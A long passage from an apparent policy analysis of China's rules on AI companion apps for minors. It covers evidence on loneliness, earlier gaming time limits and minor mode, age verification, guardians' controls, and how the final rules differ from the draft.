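A newer experiment supplied the missing comparison by having people stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or a single day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. Because of the random assignment, this is stronger evidence than any survey that AI use displaces social contact. However, the participants must have known what they had given up, and may have made a special effort to see people.

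More surprisingly, these were not companion users. A fifth of them had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Plausibly, a person who cannot ask ChatGPT asks a colleague, and the two then chat about other things. It is unclear whether people who love an AI companion would also feel better without it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research on Replika users who felt intense loss when the company changed or ended the relationship.

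Other trials have found that companions relieve loneliness, and the results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared AI with different things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes several of them:

| Comparison with an AI companion | Result for loneliness or well-being |
|---|---|
| Watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based AI | The companion relieved loneliness more |
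| Talking to a human stranger | About the same relief |
| Daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer | The human peer reduced loneliness more |
| No companion app, among college students over six weeks | The students with the app had better emotional and general well-being |

The review qualifies the comparison with a human peer because the people in that group had first met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Together, the trials suggest that the effect of an AI companion depends heavily on what it replaces. An hour with one may help a person who would otherwise have watched videos alone, but harm a person who would otherwise have been with friends.

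Users who feel less lonely can still be dependent. *Irresponsible Counselors* also describes a study in which Liu and colleagues divided companion users into types. One type, the "satisfied dependents", reported less loneliness and more problematic use than others. A provider that checks only whether its users feel better would miss this group.

### Older users

Much of the evidence on older people, by contrast, comes from care homes and from robots that cannot hold a conversation. In a trial by Banks and colleagues (2008), 38 residents of long-term care homes in the United States received visits from a living dog, Sony's robotic dog AIBO, or neither. Both kinds of visit reduced loneliness, with no significant difference between them. Robinson and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 40 residents in New Zealand to sessions with Paro, a robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when stroked,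 or to the home's usual activities. After twelve weeks of two sessions a week, the Paro group had become less lonely than the others.

Both trials had few participants, and in both the robot was present only at set times, so they offer limited evidence about a companion that is available all night. Banks and colleagues measured attachment with a questionnaire designed for pet owners and found that residents became attached to the robotic dog as well as to the real one. But attachment to a pet is normally healthy, and the questionnaire did not cover distress at separation or neglect of other people.

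New York State's Office for the Aging gave several hundred older residents ElliQ, a tabletop companion device that starts conversations. In 2023 it reported a 95% reduction in loneliness, but it was assessing its own programme and had no comparison group. The agency also reported, as a success, that users interacted with the device more than 30 times a day, although most parents would be alarmed if a 14-year-old used it that often.

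Whether an 80-year-old's reliance on an AI companion should cause alarm depends on what else is in the person's day. Chen Xiulan, the retired teacher in Changchun, told Yang (杨) that her children had their own lives and could not always be with her, and that she felt much more at ease with the speaker around. It did not lose patience when she forgot an answer and asked again. For someone who would otherwise be alone, the relevant trials are those that compared companions with solitary activities, and they favour the companion. The isolated older adults in the research that Just Security cited also benefited. The danger would be that families visit less because the device seems to provide enough company, and an experiment that lasts a few weeks is unlikely to detect that.

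Chen also asks an AI assistant on her phone whether her blood pressure medicine is safe to take with cold medicine. A wrong answer could hurt her, but scales of emotional dependence do not measure this kind of reliance.

### Whether age predicts vulnerability

In an interview with Xinhua, Fudan University psychologist Wang Zhechen argued for special protection for children and older adults. Wang said these groups may not use AI the most, but are more prone to becoming attached to it because it is always available, endlessly patient and unfailingly compliant. Wang cited no data in the interview, and the reasons given are traits of the AI that apply equally to users of any age.

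Among minors, Sun's survey offers a partial test. Primary pupils were the group most likely to want to chat only with AI, at over 24%, and 51.2% of pupils with poor relations with their teachers said the same, according to 李瑞璇 (2026), in *当AI偷走孩子的心，家校如何补位*. With Sun's own figures, that allows a comparison of age with circumstances:

| Groups compared | Difference in the share preferring AI to people |
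|---|---|
| Primary pupils and the whole sample | About 3 points |
| Very heavy and very light study load | 22.2 points |
| Very bad and very good relations with parents | 25.1 points |
| Very high and very low psychological stress | 29.6 points |
| Poor and good relations with teachers | Nearly 30 points |

The first row somewhat understates the effect of age, because the whole sample includes the primary pupils, and the other rows compare extremes. Even so, a child's age seems to matter far less than how the child is getting on at home and at school. Similarly, *I am here for you* (2025) found that a chatbot with a warm, personal manner appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

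Young adults do not look much safer than minors. 杨 cited a 2025 report by the research institute of Soul, a Chinese social networking app, which found that close to 40% of young adults turned to AI daily for emotional connection. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Gen Z Embraces AI*, almost half of the young people in another survey had used AI to meet emotional needs. Sun reported that 35.2% of pupils who used AI confided in it or chatted with it. The questions differ too much to rank the groups, and Soul has a commercial interest in the subject, but these figures do not suggest that emotional use drops sharply at 18.

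The stronger argument for protecting minors is that the same amount of use may harm them more than it harms adults. *What Parents Can See* notes that teenagers are more sensitive than adults to how others judge them and are still developing the ability to regulate emotions and control impulses. Younger adolescents are also more likely than older ones to attribute human qualities to a chatbot. It is reasonable to expect more harm as a result, but mainly on the basis of general psychology. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) calls the research on adolescents uneven and warns that findings about dependence in young adults do not automatically apply to them.

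The evidence is weaker still for older people. None of the surveys above gives a figure for users over 60 comparable to those for pupils, and the average age in the trial by Fang and colleagues was 39.9, with most participants between their late twenties and early fifties. Bereavement, illness and living alone become more common with age, and each could plausibly make a person rely on an AI companion, but that only supports 董 and 汪's objection to judging vulnerability by age alone.

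Researchers could test this directly by giving the same questionnaire to users aged 12, 40 and 75 and following them for a year or more. It would be unethical to give children a companion app to see whether they became addicted, but researchers could ask families already using one to stop for two weeks, as the ChatGPT users did. They would also need to study how the role the companion plays affects users, since none of the experiments described here involved an AI that posed as the user's son or mother. The draft banned that kind of service for older people, and the final rules ban it for minors.

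## China's earlier rules on minors' internet use

The CAC built the draft on rules that Chinese regulators had been making since 2005, mainly to stop children from playing online games too much. The laws call for "appropriate" management of children's time, but nearly all the exact hours come from notices and guidelines, which rank below even departmental rules.

### The two laws

China added a chapter on the internet to its Law on the Protection of Minors in October 2020. In China Daily's English text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Protection of Minors* (2020), Article 74 forbids companies from offering minors products that induce them to "indulge in the internet". It also requires providers of games, live streaming, audio and video, and social networking to include controls on time, permissions and spending. Article 71 requires parents to use such controls and to arrange their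 children's time online. The draft's minor mode also has providers build the controls and guardians operate them.

The law is stricter about games. Under Article 75, players must register with their real identities through a state system, and companies may not provide games to minors between 22:00 and 8:00. Article 76 bars children under 16 from opening livestreaming accounts and requires a parent's consent for those aged 16 and 17. This consent rule is probably the closest precedent for the draft's requirement that a guardian consent to a minor's use of emotional companionship services, because it covers a risky activity and not just the use of data.

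Article 63, which is outside the internet chapter, may matter as much for companions. It forbids anyone to open a minor's letters, diaries, emails or other online communications, with exceptions for parents of a child without legal capacity (in China, a child under 8), criminal investigations, national security and emergencies that threaten the minor's safety. A 15-year-old's conversations with a companion resemble a diary more than a game record. If Article 63 covers these conversations, her parents have no general right to read them, although a provider could still alert her parents if she wrote about suicide.

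The minors' law already required a parent's consent to process the data of children under 14. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also classes this data as sensitive, so a company must have a specific purpose and a real need to use it, and must write separate rules for handling it. On a companion app, these requirements cover every message a 13-year-old sends. The blanket protection ends when a child turns 14, although some information, such as health details, remains sensitive at any age.

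### The State Council's regulations

The Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, in force since 1 January 2024, made the law's general duties more specific. Article 42 requires companies to run an anti-addiction system, promptly change any content, function or rule that may make minors addicted, and publish a yearly account of this work. The duty to change functions covers product design, as Article 9 of the draft does, but it applies regardless of what the designers intended.

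"Minor mode" (未成年人模式) comes from Article 43 of the regulations, which requires companies to provide one suited to different ages, with limits on the time of day, length of use, functions and content. Article 44 adds limits on single payments and total daily spending but sets no amounts. The yearly audit in the draft's Article 15 is modeled on Article 37 of the regulations. The draft's phrase "extreme emotions" also appears in Article 23 of the regulations, as one of the effects of online content that may harm minors.

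It was unclear whether these rules applied to AI companions. Articles 43 and 44 list games, live streaming, audio and video, and social networking, followed by 等 ("and so on"), which could be read to include companions or to leave them out. The draft resolved this by explicitly requiring human-like AI services to have a minor mode.

The fines are modest for a large company. A provider that breaches Articles 42 to 45 forfeits its illegal gains and is fined one to ten times their value if they reach 1 million yuan, or 100,000 to 1 million yuan if they don't. Platforms with very many underage users or a significant influence on minors face much stricter treatment. They must assess their services' effects on minors, and can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for a serious failure to do so. The State Council left the CAC to decide which platforms fall into this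 group, and the CAC has since issued draft criteria. These also concern AI services, according to MLex's *China draft defines which platforms, AI services face extra minors-protection duties*.

### The CAC's rules on AI and on content

Article 10 of the 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers to take effective steps to prevent minors from relying excessively on such services or becoming addicted to them. It was the first of the rules to mention dependence as well as addiction, and the December 2025 draft also mentions both. The April 2023 consultation version of the clause covered users of all ages. The CAC narrowed it to minors in the final text, but the December 2025 draft again covers users of all ages.

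In January 2026, while the consultation on the human-like AI rules was open, the CAC and other departments published separate measures on online content that may harm minors. The measures took effect on 1 March. China Daily listed four categories: content that may lead minors to imitate or engage in harmful behaviour, content that may damage their values, improper use of their images, and improper disclosure or use of their personal information. Platforms may not show this material in prominent places such as home pages, pop-ups, trending searches and recommendation feeds. Fang Zengquan, Wu Jingjing and Yang Shuyi (2026) pointed out in *移动互联网未成年人模式发展定位、存在问题与创新路径* that the measures also address the risks of generative AI. But a ban on prominent display is poorly suited to AI companions, because a private conversation has no home page and a harmful message may reach only one child.

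### The hours for games

Two notices by the National Press and Publication Administration, the agency that licenses games, set the exact limits on gaming. Xiao's *People's Republic of China Legal Update* gives the terms of the first, and the agency's *Notice of the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio and Television* (2021) gives those of the second.

| For players under 18 | From 1 November 2019 | From 1 September 2021 |
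|---|---|---|
| Days | Every day | Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and statutory holidays |
| Permitted hours | 8:00 to 22:00 | 20:00 to 21:00 |
| Daily maximum | 1.5 hours, or 3 hours on public holidays | 1 hour |
| Play without an identity check | A trial of under an hour, once every 15 days per device | None |

Xiao counts weekends as public holidays under the 2019 notice, so minors would have been allowed 13.5 hours in an ordinary week. If weekends counted as ordinary days, the limit was 10.5 hours. The 2021 notice cut the weekly limit to three hours.

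The 2019 notice also capped spending. Companies could not accept payments from children under 8. Those aged 8 to 15 could spend up to 50 yuan per payment and 200 yuan a month, and those aged 16 or 17 could spend up to 100 yuan per payment and 400 yuan a month.

These rules depend on knowing which users are minors. Every Chinese citizen has a unique identity number, and game companies must check every player's number, including adults', because they can't otherwise tell who is a minor. Since 2021, all games have had to connect to a national verification system. The number gives the company its owner's age but doesn't prove that the owner is the one playing. Xiao pointed out as soon as the first notice appeared that a child could enter an adult's number, with or without the adult's permission.

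### Minor mode on the phone

In November 2024 the CAC issued guidelines for a minor mode that works across a whole phone. Until then, each app had its own minor mode and counted time separately, so a child who had used up her time in one app could open another. Under the guidelines, a single switch on the phone puts the apps and the app store into minor mode, and the phone counts the total time spent across apps.

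The CAC had published a draft of these guidelines in August 2023. The draft set daily limits of 40 minutes for children under 8, one hour for those aged 8 to 15, and two hours for those aged 16 and 17, with a reminder to rest after 30 minutes, according to The Independent's *China seeks to limit children to two hours a day*. Minors could not use their devices in this mode between 22:00 and 6:00, according to DW's *Why does China want kids to spend less time on their phones?* (2023).

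The final version also recommends a daily time limit for each age group and a shutdown at night. The age groups may have changed, since Digital Policy Alert's *Issued CAC guidelines for mobile device manufacturers, application providers* refers only to users under 16 and under 18. Parents can change these default limits. In answers carried by 新华社 (2024), a CAC official said that the limits were not compulsory or "one size fits all", and that emergency and educational functions would not count towards the daily total. The guidelines also grade content by age, with audio for children under 3 and early-learning material for those aged 3 to 8.

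A national standards committee adopted technical requirements on 2 April 2025, according to CADE's *China issues technical guideline to strengthen mobile internet protection for minors*. In late April, the phone makers Honor, OPPO, Vivo and Xiaomi and platforms including Douyin and WeChat released user manuals for the new minors' mode, according to MLex's *China officially unveil mobile Internet mode for minors* (2025).

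### Whether the gaming limits worked

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) ran the largest independent test, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*. They used records from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games and track play. The data covered about 2.4 billion player accounts in China, over a million games and seven billion hours of play, from 11 weeks before the 2019 limits to 11 weeks after. They classed an account as heavy in any week when it was used for more than four hours a day on six days. At reviewers' suggestion, they later repeated the comparison for the 2021 limits.

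| Chinese accounts in the Unity data | Before the 2019 limits | After | Before the 2021 limits | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share playing heavily in a given week | 0.77% | 0.88% | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| Average play per week | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Play went up both times, but Zendle and colleagues did not conclude that the limits had backfired. They had decided in advance that only a twofold change in the odds of heavy play would matter in practice, and the odds in 2019 rose by a factor of just 1.14. Heavy play rose even more over the same weeks in Belgium, Poland and Sweden, which had not introduced limits. The researchers also followed 10,000 accounts through the whole period and again found no reduction.

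The weak point is that the data do not include age. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its games in September 2020, and Zendle and colleagues thought the share in their own data was probably similar. If it was, and the 2019 limits cut minors' play by half, the average for all accounts would have fallen by only three minutes, from 1.64 hours a week to about 1.59. The actual average rose by seven minutes for other reasons, which would have hidden the policy's success. The twofold threshold has the same problem, because heavy play could have halved only if minors held at least half of the heavy accounts. Zendle and colleagues acknowledged that adults could have played more while minors played less, but considered an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. Their data seem to me to include too many adults to support that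 conclusion.

 

The data also cover only part of the market. Unity's records come mostly from small developers, which are the least able to check identities. Minors shut out of a Tencent game might have moved to a small developer's game, which would have reduced play at the large companies and increased it in the games the study covered.

Tencent's figures, as reported by Fang Zengquan and colleagues, show that minors' share of playing time in its domestic games had fallen to 0.2% by 2024. That is about a thirtieth of the 2020 figure. But Tencent can only count the minors it recognises, and a child who plays on a grandparent's account is counted as an adult. The fall could therefore reflect children playing less, or children switching to adults' accounts.

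Surveys avoid this problem by asking the children. In *2024中国游戏产业未成年人保护报告* (2024), the games committee of China's digital publishing association and the research firm Gamma Data reported that 75.1% of minors play for no more than three hours a week. They described this as a rise of 37.2 percentage points, which implies a starting point of about 38%. An earlier report, cited in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time, addiction* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gave 67.8% for 2021 and 75.5% for 2022. If the surveys are comparable, most minors were already playing for three hours or less in the year the limit was introduced, and the share did not rise after 2022. The games industry also has an interest in showing that the limits work, and children may understate their playing time if it breaks the rules.

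Yang and colleagues surveyed 459 rural adolescents in September 2021, March 2022 and September 2022. Weekly play on smartphones fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours among the 151 they classed as addicted, and from 2.7 to 2.4 hours among the rest. They concluded that the policy had worked. However, the first survey took place in the month the new limit took effect, so the study has no measurement from before the limit. It also has no comparison group that was exempt from it.

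The addicted group was also likely to improve because its members had scored high on a smartphone addiction questionnaire at the start. People with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, even if nothing has changed. The group's average fell from 41.4 to 29.6 points, while the other adolescents' average rose slightly.

From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online games after midnight, with no more encouraging results. Xiao, citing a 2018 study of the law, wrote that it neither reduced internet use nor gave adolescents more sleep. Yang and colleagues cited the same study but wrote that internet use fell only in the first two years.

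China's gaming limits probably reduced play on accounts registered to minors at the largest companies. It is still unknown how much less children play in total or what they do instead. Yang and colleagues cited a report that minors tend to turn to short videos when games are restricted.

### How children get round the checks

Most of the methods involve a relative and require no technical skill. Yang and colleagues listed registering with a parent's identity card, tricking a family member into passing a facial recognition check, and borrowing or buying an account. In their sample, 45% of the addicted group had no smartphone of their own and presumably played on someone else's. Many rural children live with grandparents, who may hand over a phone that is already logged in. The State Council's regulations forbid companies to rent or sell game accounts to minors, but can do little to stop grandparents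 from lending their phones.

Tong Bicheng (2024) surveyed minors in China's counties and concluded in *县域未成年人网络消费调研报告* that borrowed identities were a serious problem and that the real-name system had very little effect. The national survey data that Fang Zengquan and colleagues used are less negative. In 2025, 22% of minors said there were many ways round the anti-addiction systems in games, while 54.7% said the systems had clearly reduced their playing time or made them more careful with money. The rest did not play or had no opinion. About 29% of those with an opinion therefore thought the systems ineffective. Their article gives no sample size, and minors who know ways round the systems may be reluctant to say so.

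Minor mode is even easier to avoid. A child can register a second account, use an app as a guest or borrow another device. Most platforms let users state their own age, so the mode works mainly when families want to use it.

### How many families use minor mode

Most families do not use minor mode regularly. In the same 2025 survey, 23.9% of minors said they always or often used it, and 48.3% had never used it or did not know of it. Only 27% of parents often switched it on. The version that covers the whole phone was new that year, so later figures may be higher.

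Fang Zengquan and colleagues put much of the blame on the mode itself. Minors go online mainly for entertainment and to talk to friends, and 81.8% of them use WeChat, but the mode tends to block social functions and offer science programmes and lessons instead. A seven-year-old may not mind this, but a 16-year-old loses most of what she uses her phone for and has good reason to get around the restrictions. Platforms also have little incentive to improve the mode, because it earns them almost nothing.

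Liu Xiaochun (2025), in *从限制到调控*, attributed the weakness to companies restricting broadly because they know too little about each child. Liu argued that AI now makes it cheap enough to learn more and adjust protection to the individual. This could make the mode more tolerable for teenagers. But Liu also described minors' use of AI as highly private, and an AI companion could tailor its protection only by analysing what a child confides in it.

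### From games to companions

Some of the gaming rules would work for AI companions with little change. A night-time cut-off protects a child's sleep whether the child is playing a game or talking to a companion, and the 2019 spending caps could apply unchanged to a companion's subscriptions and virtual gifts.

Identity checks transfer less well to companion apps. The law requires a state identity system only for games, and a borrowed account causes more trouble on a companion app. A boy who plays a game on his grandmother's account only avoids the time limit, but on a companion app, the provider may take him for a 70-year-old woman and send an alert about his despair to her emergency contact.

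Time limits also leave a large gap, because educational functions do not count towards the total in the 2024 guidelines. Many pupils use the same AI assistant for homework and for company, and phones cannot easily distinguish the two uses, so the exemption suits an AI assistant less well than a dictionary.

Blocking an AI companion at a set hour is riskier than blocking a game. A child whose game stops at 21:00 loses an unfinished match, but a companion that stops at 22:00 may do so just after a child has written that she wants to hurt herself. An exception for such moments would be humane, though a lonely child could soon learn which words keep the conversation open.

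The length of a session is a poor measure of a child's attachment to an AI companion. The 2023 draft's limit of one hour a day for a 12-year-old would allow seven hours a week with a companion, more than twice the current allowance for games. That is enough time to become attached to a character, and the child may keep thinking about it at school, where that time isn't counted. The duty to change functions that may cause addiction, in Article 42 of the State Council's regulations, suits this problem better than a time limit because a regulator could use it against a character that tells a child how much it missed her.

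It would also be harder to tell whether such rules worked. Zendle and colleagues could test the gaming limits because game software records hours of play. A similar test for AI companions would need data on children's attachment from before the final rules took effect in July 2026, and existing surveys contain little such data.

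## Minor mode, age checks and guardians' powers

Most of the draft's protections for minors are in Article 12, while Articles 11, 14 and 15 add rules on registration and data. Suppose, for example, that the draft had become law and a 15-year-old girl, whose father is her guardian, downloaded a companion app.

### One family under the draft

When the girl registers, the provider must ask for the details of a guardian or emergency contact. The draft's Chinese text does not require the provider to check them, so she could enter a friend's number as her father's. Companies can ask for more, and in July 2026 the popular companion app Xingye required a guardian's name, identity number and phone number before anyone could use its minor mode, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026). A child with access to her father's identity card and phone could still supply all three.

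Because the app is an emotional companionship service, the provider then needs her father's explicit consent. 贾 and 龙 noted that this goes beyond the under-14 rule in privacy law. The CAC did not say how a man proves he is the girl's father, what happens if her mother disagrees, or whether consent expires. It is also unclear when the company would have had to contact him if she had started using a general assistant for chemistry homework and gradually begun to confide in it.

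The draft requires apps to have a minor mode, with options for time limits and regular "reality reminders" (现实提醒). The CAC did not explain this term, which could mean a message that the character is not real or a suggestion that the user do something offline. The draft also sets no specific time or spending limits, so companies choose their own. In July 2026 the companion app Zhumengdao allowed minors 40 minutes a day, reminded them to rest every 15 minutes, and capped payments at 50 yuan each and 200 yuan a month. The payment caps match the 2019 limits for gamers aged 8 to 15. The 40-minute limit, which is very short for a 17-year-old, matches what the CAC proposed in 2023 for children under 8.

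Her father also gets a set of controls, starting with real-time safety alerts. The draft does not say what triggers one. Zhang Jiyu, a law scholar at Renmin University, told Xinhua that AI systems could answer ordinary risks with supportive replies and alert designated contacts only in serious cases. With a lower threshold, the father might get a warning because his daughter is writing a horror story with the AI. More seriously, the draft makes no exception for cases where he is the cause of her distress. If she tells the companion that her father hits her, he may be the first to hear of it.

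A guardian can also read a summary of a child's use. Singer and Sheehan described this as summaries of the child's chat records, but the Chinese text refers only to "summary information" (概要信息) about use of the service, which could mean just hours and the names of characters. If a father learns that his daughter spent fifty minutes with two characters, he can judge whether she is getting enough sleep. A summary of what she said could also reveal that she is worried about being gay, which she may have chosen to keep from him. If the minors' law protects these conversations as it protects a diary, a provider should give guardians only the hours and character names.

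A guardian can block specific characters. This works for characters the company publishes, but on an app where users write their own, the minor can recreate a blocked character under a new name in minutes. The guardian can also limit the minor's time and block purchases. Blocking all purchases is more useful than capping them, because companion apps often charge in small amounts. Beijing Daily's second report, *"AI陪伴"新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026), describes a Xingye character that acquired "new secrets" after about ten exchanges, which the user could unlock for 4 yuan. At that price, a cap of 200 yuan a month would still allow fifty unlocks.

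If the girl had registered as a 19-year-old, none of these measures would have applied at first. Article 12 therefore requires providers to be able to identify minors, switch a "suspected minor" to minor mode, and offer a way to appeal. After the switch, the provider would still lack her father's phone number and his consent. Read strictly, the draft would require the companion to stop talking to her until he agreed, possibly in the middle of a conversation about why she was upset. The CAC set no deadline for appeals and did not say who decides them or what evidence is enough.

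### Who controls the chats

Article 14 of the draft bars providers from passing a user's conversations to a third party without that user's explicit consent, unless the law provides otherwise. For data collected in minor mode, the provider also needs the guardian's separate consent, meaning consent to that specific use. The Chinese sentence concerns only data that the provider gives to others, but Geopolitechs read it as requiring both consents to collect the data, and Xin Yanyan also applied the guardian's consent to collection. Such a requirement would make a minor mode very hard to run.

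Article 15's consent rule for training data does not mention guardians. A 15-year-old could apparently agree on her own to let a company train on her private messages, although her guardian could stop the company from sending the same messages to an advertiser. This looks like an oversight, since it is hard to remove what a model has learned from a conversation.

The same article requires a yearly audit of how the provider handles minors' personal information, by its own staff or an outside firm. The final rules drop the fixed yearly interval, which Geopolitechs listed as one of the ways they are looser than the draft. The change probably matters little, because Article 17 of the final rules requires audits "in accordance with relevant state provisions", and the State Council's regulations on minors already require one every year.

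The final rules also drop the requirement for a guardian's separate consent to sharing a minor's data. Instead, Article 17 requires a guardian's consent to any processing of personal information about a child under 14. Guardians therefore have more say over a 10-year-old's data than under the draft, but less over a 15-year-old's.

### A parent who wants the chats deleted

Article 14 of the draft also lets guardians ask a provider to delete a minor's chat history. Geopolitechs gives the hypothetical example of a 16-year-old who has talked to a virtual companion for years and may have no other outlet for her feelings. A parent decides she is addicted to AI and emails the platform to have the entire history deleted.

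A parent has good reason to want the power to delete a teenager's conversations with an AI companion. Years of private conversations on a company's servers can leak, and the teenager may not foresee how a leak would affect her at 25. But deletion is a poor remedy for addiction, because it is permanent and she could start again with another character the same evening. If the app uses the stored conversations as the companion's memory, deletion would also erase its memory of her. The parent could instead limit her time or block the character, and could reverse either decision later.

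For the daughter, this is much like having a parent burn her diary. A rule against parents reading her chats would not help her, because a parent can have them deleted unread. The draft gives her no right to object, and its appeal channel covers only the switch to minor mode. Article 19 of the Law on the Protection of Minors requires parents to hear a child's views before making decisions that affect the child's rights and interests, but a platform that receives an emailed deletion request cannot tell whether they did.

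By having the chat records deleted, the parent might also destroy evidence the family will need. Xin Yanyan recounted the case of a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of frequent conversation with a chatbot. His wife learned from the chat records that the chatbot had encouraged him. A parent who suspects that an app has harmed a child should save the records before asking for their deletion.

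A fair procedure would depend on age. For an 8-year-old, the parent could decide. For a 16-year-old girl, the provider could check that the request really comes from a guardian, block the character immediately if the parent wants that, tell her, and wait perhaps 30 days before deleting the record so that she can save a copy. This would protect her from a leak at the company while letting her keep the record. It would not satisfy a parent who wants no copy to exist, but at 16 her wish to keep one should count for more.

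As Xin noted, the final rules omit the guardian's power to request deletion. They also let users copy their chat history as well as delete it, which makes such a compromise easier. Guardians can still request deletion under Article 72 of the Law on the Protection of Minors, which ranks above the CAC's rules. It requires companies to delete a minor's personal information when the minor or a guardian asks, unless other laws or regulations provide otherwise. The law does not specify whose wish prevails when they disagree.

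The final rules may also end the relationship without a parent's request. If the girl's companion is a virtual boyfriend, the provider may no longer offer it to her. Some minors told Beijing Daily that after they selected "under 18", they could no longer talk to their long-standing characters, which had vanished from their profile pages.

### How a provider can tell a user's age

The day before the final rules took effect, Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026) reported a test of ten companion apps. All ten had a minor mode, but only two could verify whether a user was a minor. Most of the others let reporters in with a code sent to a phone. One, Pengpeng, let them begin a romance without registering.

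The simplest check is to ask users for a birth date or age group and require proof only from those who say they are adults. On the app talkmaker, a new user who ticked "over 18" had to enter a real name and identity number, while one who ticked "under 18" went straight to minor mode. This requires proof for the answer that a child has reason to fake. But it also prevents adults from using the app anonymously, and anyone who steals the company's database may be able to match sexual fantasies or suicidal thoughts to a legal name. An outside service that checked the number and returned only "over 18" would reduce that danger.

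Children can borrow an adult's number, as they can with games. 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026) described Zhou Qi, a final-year junior high school pupil who had used one companion app for two years and nine months. She had three adult accounts and one minor's account. The adult accounts offered mostly romantic plots and had no time limit, while the minor's account steered her towards friendship.

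A face scan can catch a borrowed identity number by comparing the user's face with the photograph on record. Beijing Daily found online posts in which minors advised each other to use a parent's identity card and hoped that the apps would not ask for a face scan, which suggests that they find the scan harder to beat. Other software estimates age from the face alone, without asking for a name. An error of three years hardly matters for a 9-year-old, but it can lead the software to classify a 17-year-old as an adult. A provider could ask everyone who looks under 21 for documents, but many young adults would then have to identify themselves. Both methods require an image of the user's face, which the user can't replace after a leak as they could a password.

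A third kind of evidence of age is the user's behaviour. Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, warned a user that the account might belong to a minor after the user mentioned growing taller and being 170 cm. Beijing Daily's reporter got the same warning after claiming to be 13, but users could close it and carry on. Zhumengdao was stricter and demanded identity verification when Southern Metropolis Daily wrote "I'm a 12-year-old student". OpenAI also estimates age, and may move ChatGPT users who are probably under 18 to a more restricted version, according to Just Security.

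This method can find a child using a parent's account, which a document check cannot. But the provider has to search every adult's private conversations for signs that the user is a child, and those signs are weak. A height of 170 cm, for example, fits many adults. The industry commentator Zhang Shule suggested to Beijing Daily that companies look for accounts active mainly after school and in the holidays, but this pattern also fits teachers. He proposed a second check or occasional face scans for doubtful accounts, which would spare most users the scan.

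A few test phrases cannot show how often such a system is wrong, and even a fairly accurate one would misjudge many people. The table gives invented figures for an app with a million users, 100,000 of them minors:

| Hypothetical detector | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Flags 60% of minors and 0.5% of adults | 60,000 | 40,000 | 4,500 |

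With the more sensitive detector, one in three flagged users is an adult. Most of these adults would probably have to show an identity document to win an appeal, so providers would collect tens of thousands of documents through a method that seemed to avoid them. The draft favours the more sensitive detector because it requires providers to switch any "suspected" minor to minor mode. In Geopolitechs' translation, the final rules require the switch only when the provider has identified the user as a minor, and they allow "other measures" instead. A company could therefore choose the less sensitive detector, which misses four times as many children.

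### What the final rules changed

The final rules keep the minor mode, but Article 14 replaces the requirement for a guardian's consent to emotional companionship with two rules. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships. For any other human-like AI service, they need a guardian's consent only if the child is under 14. When the rules came out, a CAC official mentioned growing concern about minors' mental well-being, according to CGTN.

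| What the provider wants to do | Text | User aged 10 | User aged 15 | User aged 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a virtual partner or relative | Draft | Guardian's consent | Guardian's consent | Guardian's consent |
| | Final | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Offer another emotional companion, such as a friend | Draft | Guardian's consent | Guardian's consent | Guardian's consent |
| | Final | Guardian's consent | No guardian's consent | No guardian's consent |
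| Give chats from minor mode to a third party | Draft | User's and guardian's consent | User's and guardian's consent | User's and guardian's consent |
| | Final | Guardian's consent to all processing | User's consent | User's consent |

The second row is based on the assumption that a friend does not count as a virtual intimate relationship. If so, the final rules are stricter than the draft about partners and relatives but more permissive about other companions for anyone aged 14 to 17. Neither text distinguishes 15-year-olds from 17-year-olds in these respects, although the final rules require providers to adapt guardians' controls to different age groups.

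Those controls are slightly weaker than in the draft. Guardians can still receive risk alerts, see an overview of a minor's use, block characters and restrict spending, but the alerts no longer have to arrive in real time. Time limits are listed only as a minor-mode setting, no longer as a guardian's power, so a provider could presumably let the child set them.

### A best friend, a teacher and a storybook grandmother

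The final rules do not define "virtual intimate relationship". The phrase could refer to a family or romantic role, such as brother or girlfriend, or to any very close bond. An AI best friend that remembers a child's every secret and says goodnight each evening may be closer to the child than an uncle is, but it is neither a relative nor a romantic partner, so it might be covered only under the second reading.

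The narrower reading fits Article 14 better. The rules cover only services with continuous emotional interaction, and the same article allows some of these for children under 14 with a guardian's consent. If every close bond were forbidden, guardians would have little to consent to. Companies also seem to read it this way. Beijing Daily found that Xingye's minor mode let pupils befriend a top student in a simulated library.

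The rules probably don't cover an AI physics teacher that only explains circuits. They do apply if it asks a boy every night how he is coping with his parents' divorce, although it still isn't playing a relative or partner. A 12-year-old would need a guardian's consent to talk to it, but a 15-year-old would not.

But a character's job title is a poor guide to the relationship. Southern Metropolis Daily reporters found that they could start a romance with eleven characters in PinkTalk's minor mode, including a male university student. Beijing Daily found many characters under a "romance" tag on Xingye who were described as brothers, guardians or family members, some with hundreds of thousands of conversations.

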